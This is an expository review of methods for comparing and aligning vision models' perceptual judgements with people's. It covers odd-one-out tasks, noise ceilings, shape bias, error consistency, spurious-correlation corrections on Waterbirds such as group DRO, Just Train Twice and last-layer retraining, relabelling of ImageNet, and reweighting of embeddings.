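# Aligning machine perception with human perceptual judgements: methods of correction and the choice of target

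## How human and machine readings of images are compared

A computer vision model can label an image, describe a scene in a sentence, or score how alike two pictures are. People can do the same, so researchers give the same images to models and volunteers and count how often their answers agree. *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) surveys such comparisons in cognitive science, neuroscience and machine learning. Some researchers only measure how far two systems agree. Others look for a common space in which to compare them, or change one system to make it more like the other. A "human-aligned" vision model is one that engineers have changed to be more like people, usually by fine-tuning, which means further training on a smaller, chosen set of data. The term refers to perceptual judgements, not to a model's goals or values.

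An answer counts as wrong only against some target, the reading that a model's makers want from it. Take a picture of a cat with the skin of an elephant. "Elephant" is a misreading if the target is the animal's outline, and a correct answer if the target is its surface. (Such pictures exist, and a good deal of the evidence rests on them.)

### Embeddings and similarity

A model represents an image as a list of numbers, called its embedding. ResNet-50, a 2015 image classifier common in this literature, produces 2,048 numbers per image. A single number rarely means anything a person could name, but the whole list places the image relative to other images, and this position is what matters. Lampinen and Greff (2025), in *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do*, describe embeddings as points in a high-dimensional space, with two sheep close together and a sheep and a cake far apart. Training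 determines the arrangement, and an arrangement that serves the training task can miss relations that are obvious to people. They give the example of a system that can identify hundreds of makes of car but fails to capture that cars and aeroplanes are both large vehicles made mostly of metal.

The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity. Multiply the two lists entry by entry, add up the products, and divide by the lengths of both lists:

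similarity(x, y) = (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

Cosine similarity is the sum of the products of two embeddings' matching entries, divided by the product of their lengths. The length ‖x‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The embeddings (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a sum of products of 24 and a length of 5 each, so their similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. The pair (3, 4) and (4, −3) has a similarity of 0. Doubling every number in an embedding leaves the similarity unchanged, because it depends only on direction. In *Human alignment of neural network representations*, Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022) preferred cosine similarity to the plain sum of products because it nearly always predicted human choices as well or better.

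A vision-language model takes an image and a text prompt and answers in text, so researchers can ask it for a judgement instead of calculating one. They have little choice but to do this with closed commercial models.

### Three ways to disagree

Models sometimes misread scenes that people read correctly. Murlidaran and Eckstein (2026), in *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors in a Decade of Vision-Language AI*, tracked such failures in nine models released between 2017 and 2025, using 100 film frames of complicated social situations and 100 everyday photographs. Twenty people described each image, and another fifty voted on the best description. For a frame of a boy yelping as a nurse gives him an injection, the 2017 model wrote "A young boy wearing a baseball hat and a man." Murlidaran and Eckstein sorted the failures by hand into four types: missing a relevant object, misnaming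 it, inventing one, or recognising it but leaving it out of the description. Nearly all of these errors had disappeared in the recent models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3, whose descriptions were about as close to the winning one as the best of the other human descriptions were. Two hundred images is a small sample, but the improvement is clear.

A model can also identify everything in an image correctly and still group or explain things differently from people. In Lampinen and Greff's example of a fox, a starfish and a cat, most people set the starfish apart, while most vision models set the cat apart because of superficial features such as background colour and texture. Lampinen and Greff call the models' choice wrong, which is fair if the target is the human grouping, but the models have not mistaken the cat for something else. Murlidaran and Eckstein count a similar kind of error. They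 covered about a third of each image with a black patch, in one of three positions, and recorded how much the description changed. They counted a "spatial dependence error" when the regions that mattered to a model matched those that mattered to people far less well than people matched one another. It is the only type of error in their study that recent models still occasionally make. A correct description that relies on different regions is an error only if the target includes what people base their answers on as well as the answers themselves.

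Models are sometimes right where people are wrong. In *More Accurate, Less Human*, Athreya and Malladi (2026) had 45 models name 80 black silhouettes from 16 options and compared them with ten human observers. Thirty-four of the models were more accurate than the people. The study scored agreement with the true label separately from agreement with the most common human answer. When the most common human answer is wrong, no model can match both, and a model trained towards that answer would have to learn the mistake.

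A machine's mistake about the scene is an error under every target if people do not make the same mistake. Whether the other two kinds of disagreement count as errors depends on the target.

### The odd-one-out task

Much of the evidence on grouping comes from a test in which a person looks at three images and picks the one least like the other two, which amounts to picking the most similar pair. Muttenthaler and colleagues point out that this avoids a weakness of rating scales, since one person's "7 out of 10 similar" may be another's 5.

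The largest collection of such judgements belongs to THINGS, a database of objects that English speakers can name. *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations* (Hebart, Contier and colleagues, 2023) reports 4.70 million responses from 12,340 people to images of 1,854 objects. The responses cover less than 0.5% of the 1.06 billion possible triplets, but every pair of objects appeared at least once and about eight times on average. The participants were paid workers on the crowdsourcing platform Amazon Mechanical Turk, with a mean age of about 37 among those who gave their age, according to *Distributed representations of behaviour-derived object dimensions in the human visual system*.

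Researchers compute the model's similarity for each of the three pairs of images and take the image outside the most similar pair as the model's odd one out. To get probabilities instead of a single choice, they apply a softmax, which raises e to the power of each similarity and divides each result by the sum of all three. If a model gives cat and dog a similarity of 0.8, cat and car 0.3, and dog and car 0.2, the car is the odd one out, with a probability of about 0.46.

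| Odd one out | Remaining pair | Similarity | e to that power | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| car | cat, dog | 0.8 | 2.23 | 0.46 |
| dog | cat, car | 0.3 | 1.35 | 0.28 |
| cat | dog, car | 0.2 | 1.22 | 0.25 |

The car is the odd one out with probability 0.46 (2.23 divided by the sum, 4.80). This probability is low for such an easy triplet, as much because of the formula as because of the model. *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (Avitan and Golan, 2025) first divides each similarity by a constant, the temperature. At a temperature of 0.1, the same three similarities make the car the odd one out with probability 0.99. Changing the temperature changes the probabilities but not their ranking. The paper sets the temperature so that a model's simulated answers vary about as much as people's do. Without a step like this, the raw probability is a poor guide to the model's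 confidence.

In a comparison with a reference image, the experimenter fixes one image as the reference and asks participants which of two others looks closer to it. The model's answer is the candidate whose embedding is more similar to the reference's. Guessing is right half the time, compared with a third in the odd-one-out task. The candidates are often distorted copies of the reference, say one blurred and one with shifted colours, so the judgement depends on appearance and hardly at all on what kind of thing the picture shows. Muttenthaler and colleagues note that the embeddings that best match human judgements of distorted copies come from the middle layers of small networks, while those that best match odd-one-out choices come from the final layers.

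Athreya and Malladi give another reason to doubt that "human-likeness" is a single quantity. They ranked 45 models on four grouping tasks, and the correlations between the rankings ranged from only 0.15 to 0.62.

### The noise ceiling

People disagree about which of three images is the odd one out. Muttenthaler and colleagues observe that the choice is easy for cat, dog and candelabra but not for knife, table and candelabra. A fair test of a model has to allow for this disagreement by using the noise ceiling, the level of agreement people reach among themselves.

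Avitan and Golan measured how often one person's answer matched the most common answer among the others, using 1,000 triplets, each judged by about 30 people. They calculated the share of people who matched for each triplet, then averaged over all the triplets. If 20 of 30 people choose the car, 6 the cat and 4 the dog, only the 20 match the most common answer among the others, so the triplet scores 67 per cent. The average was 67.8 per cent.

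Hebart and colleagues used a simpler method, averaging the share of people who gave each triplet's most common answer, and got 67.7 and 68.7 per cent on two newer sets of triplets. They acknowledge that this estimate is slightly high, because it always credits the most common answer in the sample, even if it led only by chance. Leaving one person out can give an estimate that is too low. If 15 people choose the car and 15 choose the cat, each person left out disagrees with the majority of the remaining 29, so the triplet scores zero. Both methods still give about two thirds.

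A model that gives one answer per triplet can score at most about 68 per cent, by always choosing the most popular answer, while guessing scores 33 per cent. Before any fitting to human data, the 30 models that Avitan and Golan tested scored between 37 and 54 per cent. The top score is about three fifths of the way from chance to the maximum.

A second, much higher ceiling is how consistently one person answers. When Hebart and colleagues showed a person the same triplet again, some 16 to 20 triplets later, the person repeated the earlier choice 86 per cent of the time. They treat this figure as an upper bound because memory may have helped. Even so, much of the disagreement in THINGS seems to be between people who each have a fairly steady view. Athreya and Malladi use 86 per cent as their ceiling, so "near the ceiling" means different things in different papers.

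### Shape against texture

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) tested which cue decides how an image is classified when shape and texture conflict. The experiment started with photographs of objects and textures, all of which four standard networks could already classify. It then used style transfer, which repaints one image with the surface of another, to combine them into 1,280 hybrids, including a cat with elephant skin. Shape and texture each came from one of 16 categories, such as cat, elephant, bottle or truck. People saw a hybrid for 300 milliseconds, then a burst of visual noise, then a grid of 16 icons to click on. The instructions were neutral and told them there was no right or wrong answer.

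The score is the shape bias. Among answers that name either the shape or the texture, it is the share that name the shape:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

People scored 95.9 per cent on shape bias, the tendency to classify an object by its shape rather than its texture. ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet (a standard collection of labelled photographs), scored 22.1 per cent, and three other networks of the period scored between 17 and 43. These are historical figures. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, 2024) found that most vision-language models scored between 53 and 74 per cent when they had to choose from a list of labels.

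The formula for shape bias leaves out every answer that matches neither cue. Suppose a model's answer matches the shape on 600 images, the texture on 200 and neither on 400. Its shape bias is 75 per cent, although it missed both cues on a third of the images. Gavrikov and colleagues point out that a model could reach a perfect shape bias if all its texture answers were replaced by answers that match neither cue, so they also report accuracy. They exclude 80 of the 1,280 images because the shape and texture in those images belong to the same category and do not conflict.

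A more awkward objection concerns the hybrid images. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledged that many were hard for both people and networks to recognise. According to *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022), the images also seem to contain far more texture than shape, since texture fills the background as well as the object. In that paper's experiments, ResNet-50's preference for texture rose as a whitened background was gradually restored. So the figure of 22 per cent partly reflects how Geirhos and colleagues made their images. The objection does less to weaken the evidence for a gap between people and networks, because the people saw the same images and still answered by shape.

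### Error consistency

Two observers can be equally accurate and fail on entirely different images. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed error consistency to tell whether they fail on the same ones. It starts from the share of images on which both are right or both are wrong, and corrects for the overlap that luck alone would produce. For observers with accuracies p₁ and p₂, the overlap expected by chance is

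c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

and error consistency is

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

where c_obs is the overlap actually observed. Two observers who are each right 80 per cent of the time will agree on 68 per cent of images by luck. If they in fact agree on 84 per cent, κ is 0.16/0.32, or 0.5. Zero means no more overlap than chance, and 1 means that they fail on exactly the same images.

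On the texture-shape hybrids, people had an error consistency of 0.331 with one another. ResNet-50 scored only 0.068 with people, but 0.711 with a brain-inspired network of quite different design. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that people and these networks very probably used different strategies. Shared errors are necessary for a shared strategy but do not prove one, just as two sorting programs can return identical lists by different steps.

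Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, show that κ cannot be high when people and a model differ greatly in accuracy, a limitation that matters more as models improve. If people are right on 75 per cent of images and a model is right on 95 per cent, κ can be no higher than 0.27. It reaches that value when people also miss every image the model gets wrong, which gives an observed agreement of 80 per cent against 72.5 per cent expected by chance. A model can therefore score as less human-like because it is more accurate. The estimates are also noisy. With 400 trials, the 95 per cent confidence interval is still about 0.2 wide, roughly the size of the human-machine difference reported in earlier studies. When Klein and colleagues reanalysed a well-known comparison of 52 models, they confirmed the gap between people and machines but not the ranking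 of neighbouring models. They recommend at least 1,000 trials, at a difficulty where observers get about three quarters right.

Of the 34 models that beat the human observers on the silhouettes, Athreya and Malladi found only four whose error consistency with people matched the consistency between people. They deny that the arithmetic produces this split, and the four models do show that high accuracy and human-like errors can go together. But the silhouette set has only 80 images, far fewer than Klein and colleagues advise, so the count of four could easily change with a larger set.

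### Where a correction can go

Engineers can change how a model reads images in three ways. They can change the training data, either by making some examples count more than others or by altering the images, as Geirhos and colleagues did when they retrained ResNet-50 on pictures with scrambled textures. They can adjust the weights, the internal numbers set during training, by fine-tuning a finished model on human judgements or on imitations of them, such as AligNet, a set of millions of machine-generated odd-one-out choices. With a vision-language model, they can also reword the prompt to ask for the shape or the texture by name, without changing the model.

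None of these comparisons determines what a model's reading should be corrected towards. An engineer who wants the model to separate the starfish from the fox and the cat needs to know how people group animals. But if the goal is to name silhouettes correctly, the engineer needs the true labels, because correcting the model towards human answers would make it worse on the silhouettes that most people misname.

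## The view that a model should report what is in the picture: reweighting the training data

The simplest target is what is in the picture, so a model's answer is right if the thing it reports is there. On this view, human judgement is one way of finding out what an image shows, and it should not be the standard where a better way exists. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of medicine, where engineers may want a system that does better than people rather than one that copies how people decide.

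On this view, most misreadings happen because the model has learned a cue that went with the right label in training but fails elsewhere. If so, engineers can correct them by changing how much each training image counts, without collecting human judgements of, for example, how similar a fox is to a cat.

### Shortcuts

Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails when conditions change. Cows in training photographs usually stand on grass, so a network can score well by detecting grass, but it then misses a cow on a beach. A network trained to find pneumonia in X-rays did well on scans from several hospitals but surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token on the scan, and could predict pneumonia fairly well by combining that with the hospital's pneumonia rate.

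Ordinary testing hides the problem because the test images usually come from the same source as the training images and contain the same coincidence. Geirhos and colleagues show this with a toy network that sorts stars from moons. In training, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network easily classified new images with the same layout but did no better than chance when the shapes moved, because it had learned to tell them apart by location. Collecting more data of the same kind does not reliably help. Cows, for example, really do spend most of their time on grass, so most new photographs will show them there too.

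The standard test case for corrections is Waterbirds, which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built by pasting photographs of birds onto photographs of places. The model has to say whether the bird is a waterbird or a landbird. The 4,795 training images fall into four groups:

| | Water background | Land background |
|---|---|---|
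| Waterbird | 1,057 | 56 |
| Landbird | 184 | 3,498 |

A rule that used only the background would classify 95 per cent of these images correctly and the other 240 incorrectly. Such a failure barely lowers average accuracy, so researchers also report worst-group accuracy, which is the model's lowest accuracy on any of the four groups.

### Giving each group equal weight

Training adjusts a model to reduce its loss, a number that is high when the model gives the correct label a low probability. Standard training minimises the plain average over all n images:

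L = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓᵢ

where ℓᵢ is the loss on image i. Every image counts the same, so large groups dominate. The simplest correction averages within each group first, and then across the m groups:

L = (1/m) Σ_g (1/n_g) Σ_{i in g} ℓᵢ

where n_g is the number of images in group g. Take 100 waterbirds, 95 on water and 5 on land. Each group gets half the total weight, so a water image has a weight of 0.5/95, or about 0.0053, and a land image has 0.5/5, or 0.1. Each land image now counts 19 times as much as a water image.

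Comparing two possible models shows the effect. Suppose one relies on the background and has a loss of 0.1 on the water images and 2.0 on the land images. The other relies on the bird, which is harder to learn, and has a loss of 0.3 on both.

| Quantity minimised | Model relying on background | Model relying on bird |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.195 | 0.3 |
| Equal group weights | 1.05 | 0.3 |
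| Loss of the worst group | 2.0 | 0.3 |

Standard training favours the first model and equal weighting favours the second. The labels are the same in both cases, and only the penalty for a mistake on a rare image differs.

Engineers can get the same balance by discarding images. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, cut every group down to the size of the smallest, which on Waterbirds leaves 224 images out of 4,795. A model trained on these images reached a worst-group accuracy of 89.1 per cent, compared with 87.6 for reweighting and 87.1 for group distributionally robust optimisation, a more elaborate method. The differences are within the error bars, so discarding 95 per cent of the data did not measurably reduce worst-group accuracy.

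### Group distributionally robust optimisation

Equal weights depend only on group sizes, and some groups are harder to learn than others at any size. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, minimises the loss of whichever group is currently doing worst:

minimise over models: max_g (1/n_g) Σ_{i in g} ℓᵢ

In the version by Sagawa and colleagues, each group has a weight q_g. After each batch of images, the algorithm multiplies each group's weight by e^(step size × loss), using a small step size, and rescales the weights to add up to one. It then updates the model, with each group's contribution scaled by its weight. If two groups start with a weight of 0.5 each and have losses of 0.1 and 2.0, a step size of 0.1 moves the weights to about 0.45 and 0.55, and the second group keeps gaining weight until its loss falls.

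This did not work well at first, because a large network can memorise 56 awkward images. Its training loss is then close to zero in every group, so reweighting the groups has little effect. With ordinary settings, standard training and group DRO both classified every Waterbirds training image correctly, but their worst-group accuracies on new images were only 60.0 and 76.9 per cent. Sagawa and colleagues then added a strong penalty on large internal weights, which stops the network from memorising everything. Group DRO rose to 84.6 per cent, while standard training fell to 21.3, because when a network cannot fit every image, minimising the average loss favours the common images over the rare ones. A further adjustment that puts more emphasis on small groups, which are easier to memorise, raised group DRO to 90.5 per cent.

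### Just Train Twice

Both methods need someone to record the background of every training image as well as the bird. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, avoid this by using a first model's mistakes as a stand-in for the groups. They train an ordinary model for a limited number of passes through the data, so that it learns the easy pattern but has not yet memorised the exceptions, and collect the training images it gets wrong into an error set E. They then train a second model from the start, with each image in E repeated λ times:

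L = λ Σ_{i in E} ℓᵢ + Σ_{i not in E} ℓᵢ

On Waterbirds, the error set contained 87.5 per cent of the worst group, waterbirds on land. These images made up 19.1 per cent of the set but only 1.2 per cent of the training data. The set's effect seems to come from its mix of groups rather than the particular images, because worst-group accuracy fell by only 0.7 points when Liu and colleagues swapped each image in the set for a random one from the same group.

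### Retraining the last layer

A classifier such as ResNet-50 first turns an image into an embedding, and its last layer then weighs the numbers in the embedding to choose a label. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, examined which stage is at fault when a network relies on the background. They trained a network on Waterbirds in the usual way and then tested it with the birds on plain grey. Its worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8 to 93.7 per cent. For a network trained only on birds against their usual backgrounds, it rose from 38.4 to 94 per cent. So the embedding already contained the information needed to tell the birds apart, but the last layer gave too much weight to the background.

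Their remedy, deep feature reweighting, does not change the embedding. They train the network normally on all the data, discard the last layer, and fit a new one on a small set with equal numbers from each group. On Waterbirds they fitted ten layers on different balanced samples and averaged them. The new layer is an ordinary logistic regression, so fitting it takes minutes on a single graphics chip, even with more than a million images.

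Retraining the last layer can only use what the embedding retains. In a harder test, Kirichenko and colleagues stacked a handwritten digit on top of a photograph of a car or truck, with the digit perfectly predicting the label during training. The network had not learned the vehicles well enough for a new last layer to recover them. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (*Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, 2024) note that a network can also discard useful information before its last layer, and they improved worst-group results by using features from all the layers. Last-layer retraining also did little to reduce reliance on texture. Retraining the last layer on pictures with scrambled textures raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 21.4 to only 34.0 per cent, compared with 81.4 per cent for a network trained on them from scratch.

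### The Waterbirds record

All the figures in this table are percentages for ResNet-50, from papers published between 2019 and 2022.

| Method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 97.0 | 63.7 | Sagawa and colleagues |
| Equal group weights | 95.1 | 88.0 | Sagawa and colleagues |
| Group DRO | 93.5 | 91.4 | Sagawa and colleagues |
| Just Train Twice | 93.3 | 86.7 | Liu and colleagues |
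| Last-layer retraining | 94.2 | 92.9 | Kirichenko and colleagues |

The ranking of the methods means little because standard training itself scores from 63.7 to 85.5 per cent on the worst group across the main comparisons in these papers and in Idrissi and colleagues' paper, and it scores even lower under other settings. The gain over standard training is better supported, since each paper finds one under its own conditions.

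Every correction also lowered average accuracy. This is awkward for a view based only on the facts, because a background is evidence about the object. If ducks are usually on water, then water makes "duck" more likely, and a model that ignores it will make more mistakes on a typical set of photographs. Compared with standard training in the same paper, the corrections in the table lowered average accuracy by between two and four points and raised accuracy on the worst group by between 14 and 28 points. The true labels do not determine whether this trade-off is worthwhile, which depends on where the model will be used and which mistakes matter.

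### Large pretrained models

The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is that the problem has shrunk in some models trained on billions of images but not in others, even though a collection that size contains plenty of ducks on lawns.

Much of this evidence concerns CLIP and its relatives. OpenAI trained the original CLIP on 400 million captioned images. CLIP places images and text in the same space and labels an image by finding the closest caption, so it can attempt Waterbirds without being trained on it. *Representation-Level Counterfactual Calibration for Debiased Zero-Shot Recognition* (2025) reports worst-group accuracies between 35 and 53 per cent for four versions of CLIP. One version recognised 88 per cent of landbirds on land and 35 per cent of those on water. The imbalance remains when the model can decline to answer. In *The Margin Knows the Background* (2026), OpenAI's CLIP answered only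 for the roughly 70 per cent of images on which it was most confident. In one of the paper's two set-ups, it was wrong on 6.9 per cent of those images overall, but on 24.0 per cent in the worst group.

Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, tested 194 models of this kind, with up to 3.6 billion parameters. Their hardest test, UrbanCars, combines two misleading cues, such as a city street and a traffic light in a picture of a pickup truck. Larger models were better at ordinary ImageNet classification (a rank correlation of 0.68), but size had almost no relation to worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars (0.05). Among models that differed only in size, the larger ones did about 4 points worse on average, though accuracy rose with size nearly as often as it fell. Three models with ImageNet accuracies between 83 and 85 per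 cent had worst-group accuracies of 31, 74 and 86 per cent.

The amount of training data was a better guide, with a correlation of 0.41. Sarridis and colleagues also credit careful data selection with gains of up to 25 points, but their own figures make this doubtful. The 25-point gap is between a filtered collection and an unfiltered one of similar size, averaged over models with different architectures. In the same study, a filtered and an unfiltered selection of about a billion images from the same pool both averaged 62.0 per cent. Selection probably helps only when it happens to break up the misleading pattern.

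Reweighting still works on these models. In *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026), one of the methods tested on a CLIP model retrains the last layer with extra weight on held-out images that the model gets wrong. This method reached 92.9 per cent average and 88.9 per cent worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, close to the older results with ResNet-50.

Models that answer in text have the same weakness. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) collected real questions that GPT-4o had got wrong because of a misleading cue and built 1,364 multiple-choice questions around 124 such cues. The best of 15 models scored 37.1 per cent. This score doesn't show how often models fail in ordinary use, because the questions were built from failures, and the models are now old. But Qwen3-VL-8B, a smaller and newer model, also had the problem. In *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in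 Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), it scored 73.8 per cent on another test of misleading cues, and 88.7 per cent after further training designed to remove the false associations. Fine-tuning also greatly raised accuracy on the SpuriVerse questions, to 78.4 per cent, when the training examples stressed the misleading cues. The gain carried over to cues that were not in the training set, so the new examples seem to have taught something general about using the whole image.

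### Who decides which cue is misleading

Sagawa and colleagues say that they define groups from prior knowledge of the false correlation, which in Waterbirds they had created themselves. Nothing in the images marks the bird as the subject and the water as a distraction. Kirichenko and colleagues also ran the task in reverse, with the same images and groups, by asking the network to name the background, which made the bird the misleading cue. Geirhos and colleagues agree that which rule counts as the intended one is "in the eye of the beholder", and that a network cannot work it out from the training data.

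Methods that infer the groups still need some group labels for tuning. Just Train Twice has settings to choose, such as how long to train the first model and how many times to repeat the images it misclassifies. Liu and colleagues chose them by checking worst-group accuracy on a smaller set of images with the backgrounds recorded. When they chose by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 86.7 to 62.5 per cent, below what standard training achieves when tuned for the worst group. A set of 119 labelled images was enough to keep the benefit, but somebody has to know what to label, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the person using the method must already be aware of the false correlation.

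Idrissi and colleagues found the same with seven methods, including standard training. When they chose the model without group labels, worst-group accuracy, averaged over two image and two text benchmarks, fell by 10 to 24 points. They conclude that group labels matter more for choosing a model than for training it.

Conditions outside the benchmarks are worse. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) compared group DRO, last-layer retraining and several newer methods using little data and a very strong false correlation, which was also present in the images used for choosing the model. Those images contained so few exceptions to the correlation that the choice of model became unreliable. Delzer and Bender also tried to find the groups automatically by clustering maps of the pixels that had influenced each decision,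 but this worked poorly when the cue was complex or the exceptions were rare. The most consistent method in the comparison altered images until the classifier changed its answer, then added them to the training set.

Even a correctly named group can be too coarse. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed which species made up the rare groups in Waterbirds, and most existing methods lost a good deal of worst-group accuracy. Some images do not clearly belong to one group, so *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group* (2023) replaces the group label with a probability for each group.

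Better tools will find more cues that nobody thought of. *SPELUNKA* (2026) searches for unexpected associations in vision-language models and gives them readable names, without needing a classification task. The resulting list is useful, but someone has to decide which associations are mistakes. An association between snow and wolves is a mistake in a system that identifies animals but sensible in one that estimates where a photograph was taken.

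None of this refutes the view. I don't think it is enough for the objection to show that people choose the question. Once someone has asked which bird is in the picture, the water behind it is not part of the bird, whatever anyone expects.

People choose the question and the range of conditions in which the answer has to hold, but the correct answer depends on the world. This defence works as long as the answers treated as correct do depend on the world.

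### Who decides what the label is

In practice the labels come from annotators. ImageNet's makers searched the internet for pictures of a given class and asked people whether each picture contained it. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) points out that this tests only one suggested label, and its own annotators chose from several instead. Annotators can accept a label that they would reject if they saw a better one next to it. Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, give the example of a picture labelled "quill" that shows a feather boa.

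Beyer and colleagues relabelled the 50,000 images that researchers use to test ImageNet models, and their procedure involved a series of decisions:

1. A group of models proposed labels for each image. Where they all agreed with the original label, it stayed without any human check, which settled about half the images.
2. Five people judged each proposed label for the rest. They were to answer "yes" if they were 95 per cent sure the object was there, "no" if they were 95 per cent sure it was not, and "maybe" otherwise.
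3. A statistical model estimated how error-prone each person was and combined the answers. For animals, it counted the original label as a sixth opinion, because the original labels drew indirectly on expert websites.
4. The 3,163 images left without a label dropped out of the test.

Each step is sensible, but a different choice at any of them would have changed some of the new labels. The new labels were still an improvement. Beyer and colleagues scored the original labels against the new ones, treating the original labels as a model's answers. The original labels scored 90.0 per cent, and two models scored 90.5.

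They also found that models had learned which of several correct labels ImageNet's labelling procedure tends to record. Pictures labelled "desktop computer", for example, usually also contain a monitor and a keyboard, which are both ImageNet classes. A model that picked at random among the correct labels would match the original label about 30 per cent of the time, but two strong models matched it 71 per cent of the time. Reweighting the data by background would not correct this shortcut.

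A second relabelling shows how much the labels depend on the annotation rules. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026), seven trained annotators went through the same 50,000 images with help from models. They judged about 12 per cent of the original labels to be wrong and found no ImageNet object in 3.8 per cent of the images. A third of the images had more than one correct label, compared with between 11 and 22 per cent in four earlier efforts to relabel the same images. The annotators first labelled every object they could find, including some only a few dozen pixels across, but the labels came to depend on how hard each annotator looked, so they switched to labelling objects that a person notices straight away. Under the new labels and more permissive scoring, GPT-5.4's accuracy rose from 72.5 to 77.6 per cent, while that of EVA-02, a conventionally trained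 classifier, hardly changed.

The best reply is that people can check labels against the world. One ImageNet picture had the label "Saharan horned viper". Volkov and colleagues traced the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah and changed the label to "sidewinder", a different snake that looks almost the same to a non-expert. The original annotators were wrong, and a majority vote among a thousand similar annotators could have been wrong too. The Waterbirds dataset also had mislabelled birds, and *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* includes a test on a corrected version. These labels would not count as errors if the target were simply what people say. People can also check measurable properties, such as whether two lines in an illusion are equally long.

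But the snake example also shows a limit of this approach. The species was settled by where the photograph came from, which is not in the picture. If the two species look alike, the most useful evidence in the image may be the plants and sand around the snake, and reweighting trains a model to ignore such cues.

Further checking cannot settle other labels. Volkov and colleagues had to decide whether a toy gun is a gun and whether a face in a mirror is a face, and they added tags for imitations and reflections. Tracing the photograph would not have helped, because everyone already knew what the object was. ImageNet has separate classes for "sunglass" and "sunglasses", and nobody can tell them apart by inspecting the eyewear. Hair colour, a common test for reweighting methods, also has unclear boundaries. Sarridis and colleagues counted "golden" hair as blonde but not "auburn". More annotators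 would not find the true boundary, though their answers could show how widely people disagree about it. All seven annotators in the ImageNet project had European backgrounds, so they had to look up garments such as the abaya online. Someone who wears an abaya might define that class differently without either side being mistaken about what is in the photograph.

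## The view that a model should share people's concepts: fine-tuning on odd-one-out judgements

Even perfect labels don't specify how the labelled things relate to one another. Every annotator may agree that a photograph shows a lizard, but the photograph doesn't determine whether the lizard belongs with a cat or with a fern of the same green. People usually group animals with animals. If a model should share people's concepts, it should do the same, and grouping the lizard with the fern is an error even if the model labels both correctly.

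Ordinary training does little to produce this grouping. Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues (2023), in *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments*, point out that a network trained to sort ImageNet into 1,000 classes only has to keep the classes apart. Training does not reward it for placing tabby cats nearer to other cats than to raccoons. Training on images and captions has the same problem, because once a cluster of images is far enough from everything else, its exact position barely affects the loss. The resulting models separate close categories well but place broad ones badly. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, found that a standard image classifier's embeddings placed lizards close to some plants and fruits because of similar textures, colours or backgrounds.

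They also expect a practical benefit from moving the lizard's embedding closer to those of other animals. One picture of a lizard labelled "animal" should then help a model recognise a dog as an animal.

### Weighting the numbers in an embedding

The early methods left the network alone and changed only how researchers calculated similarity from its embeddings. Peterson, Abbott and Griffiths (2017), in *Evaluating (and improving) the correspondence between deep neural networks and human representations*, gave each number in the embedding a weight:

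s_ij = Σ_k w_k f_ik f_jk

Here f_ik is the k-th number in the embedding of image i, and w_k is the weight for that position. Suppose each embedding has two numbers, the first high for green surfaces and the second high for animals. The lizard is (2, 1), the fern (2, 0) and the cat (0, 2). With equal weights of 1, the lizard has a similarity of 4 to the fern and 2 to the cat. With weights of 0.2 and 3, these similarities become 0.8 and 6, so the lizard is now more similar to the cat.

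To find the weights, Peterson and colleagues collected similarity ratings from 0 to 10 for every pair of images within six sets of 120 photographs. They then fitted the weights by regression, with a penalty on large weights. The table gives the share of the variation in human ratings that VGG's similarities explained. VGG is a 2014 classifier that represents each image as 4,096 numbers.

| Photographs | No weights | Weights, new pairs | Weights, new images | Reliability of human ratings |
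|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 0.58 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| Furniture | 0.19 | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| Fruit | 0.27 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.57 |

The gain was much smaller on images not used in the fitting. The weights also transferred badly from one kind of object to another. Weights fitted to fruit explained only 0.14 of the variation for animals, compared with 0.58 without weights. Fitting all six sets together worked better and raised the overall figure from 0.30 to 0.60.

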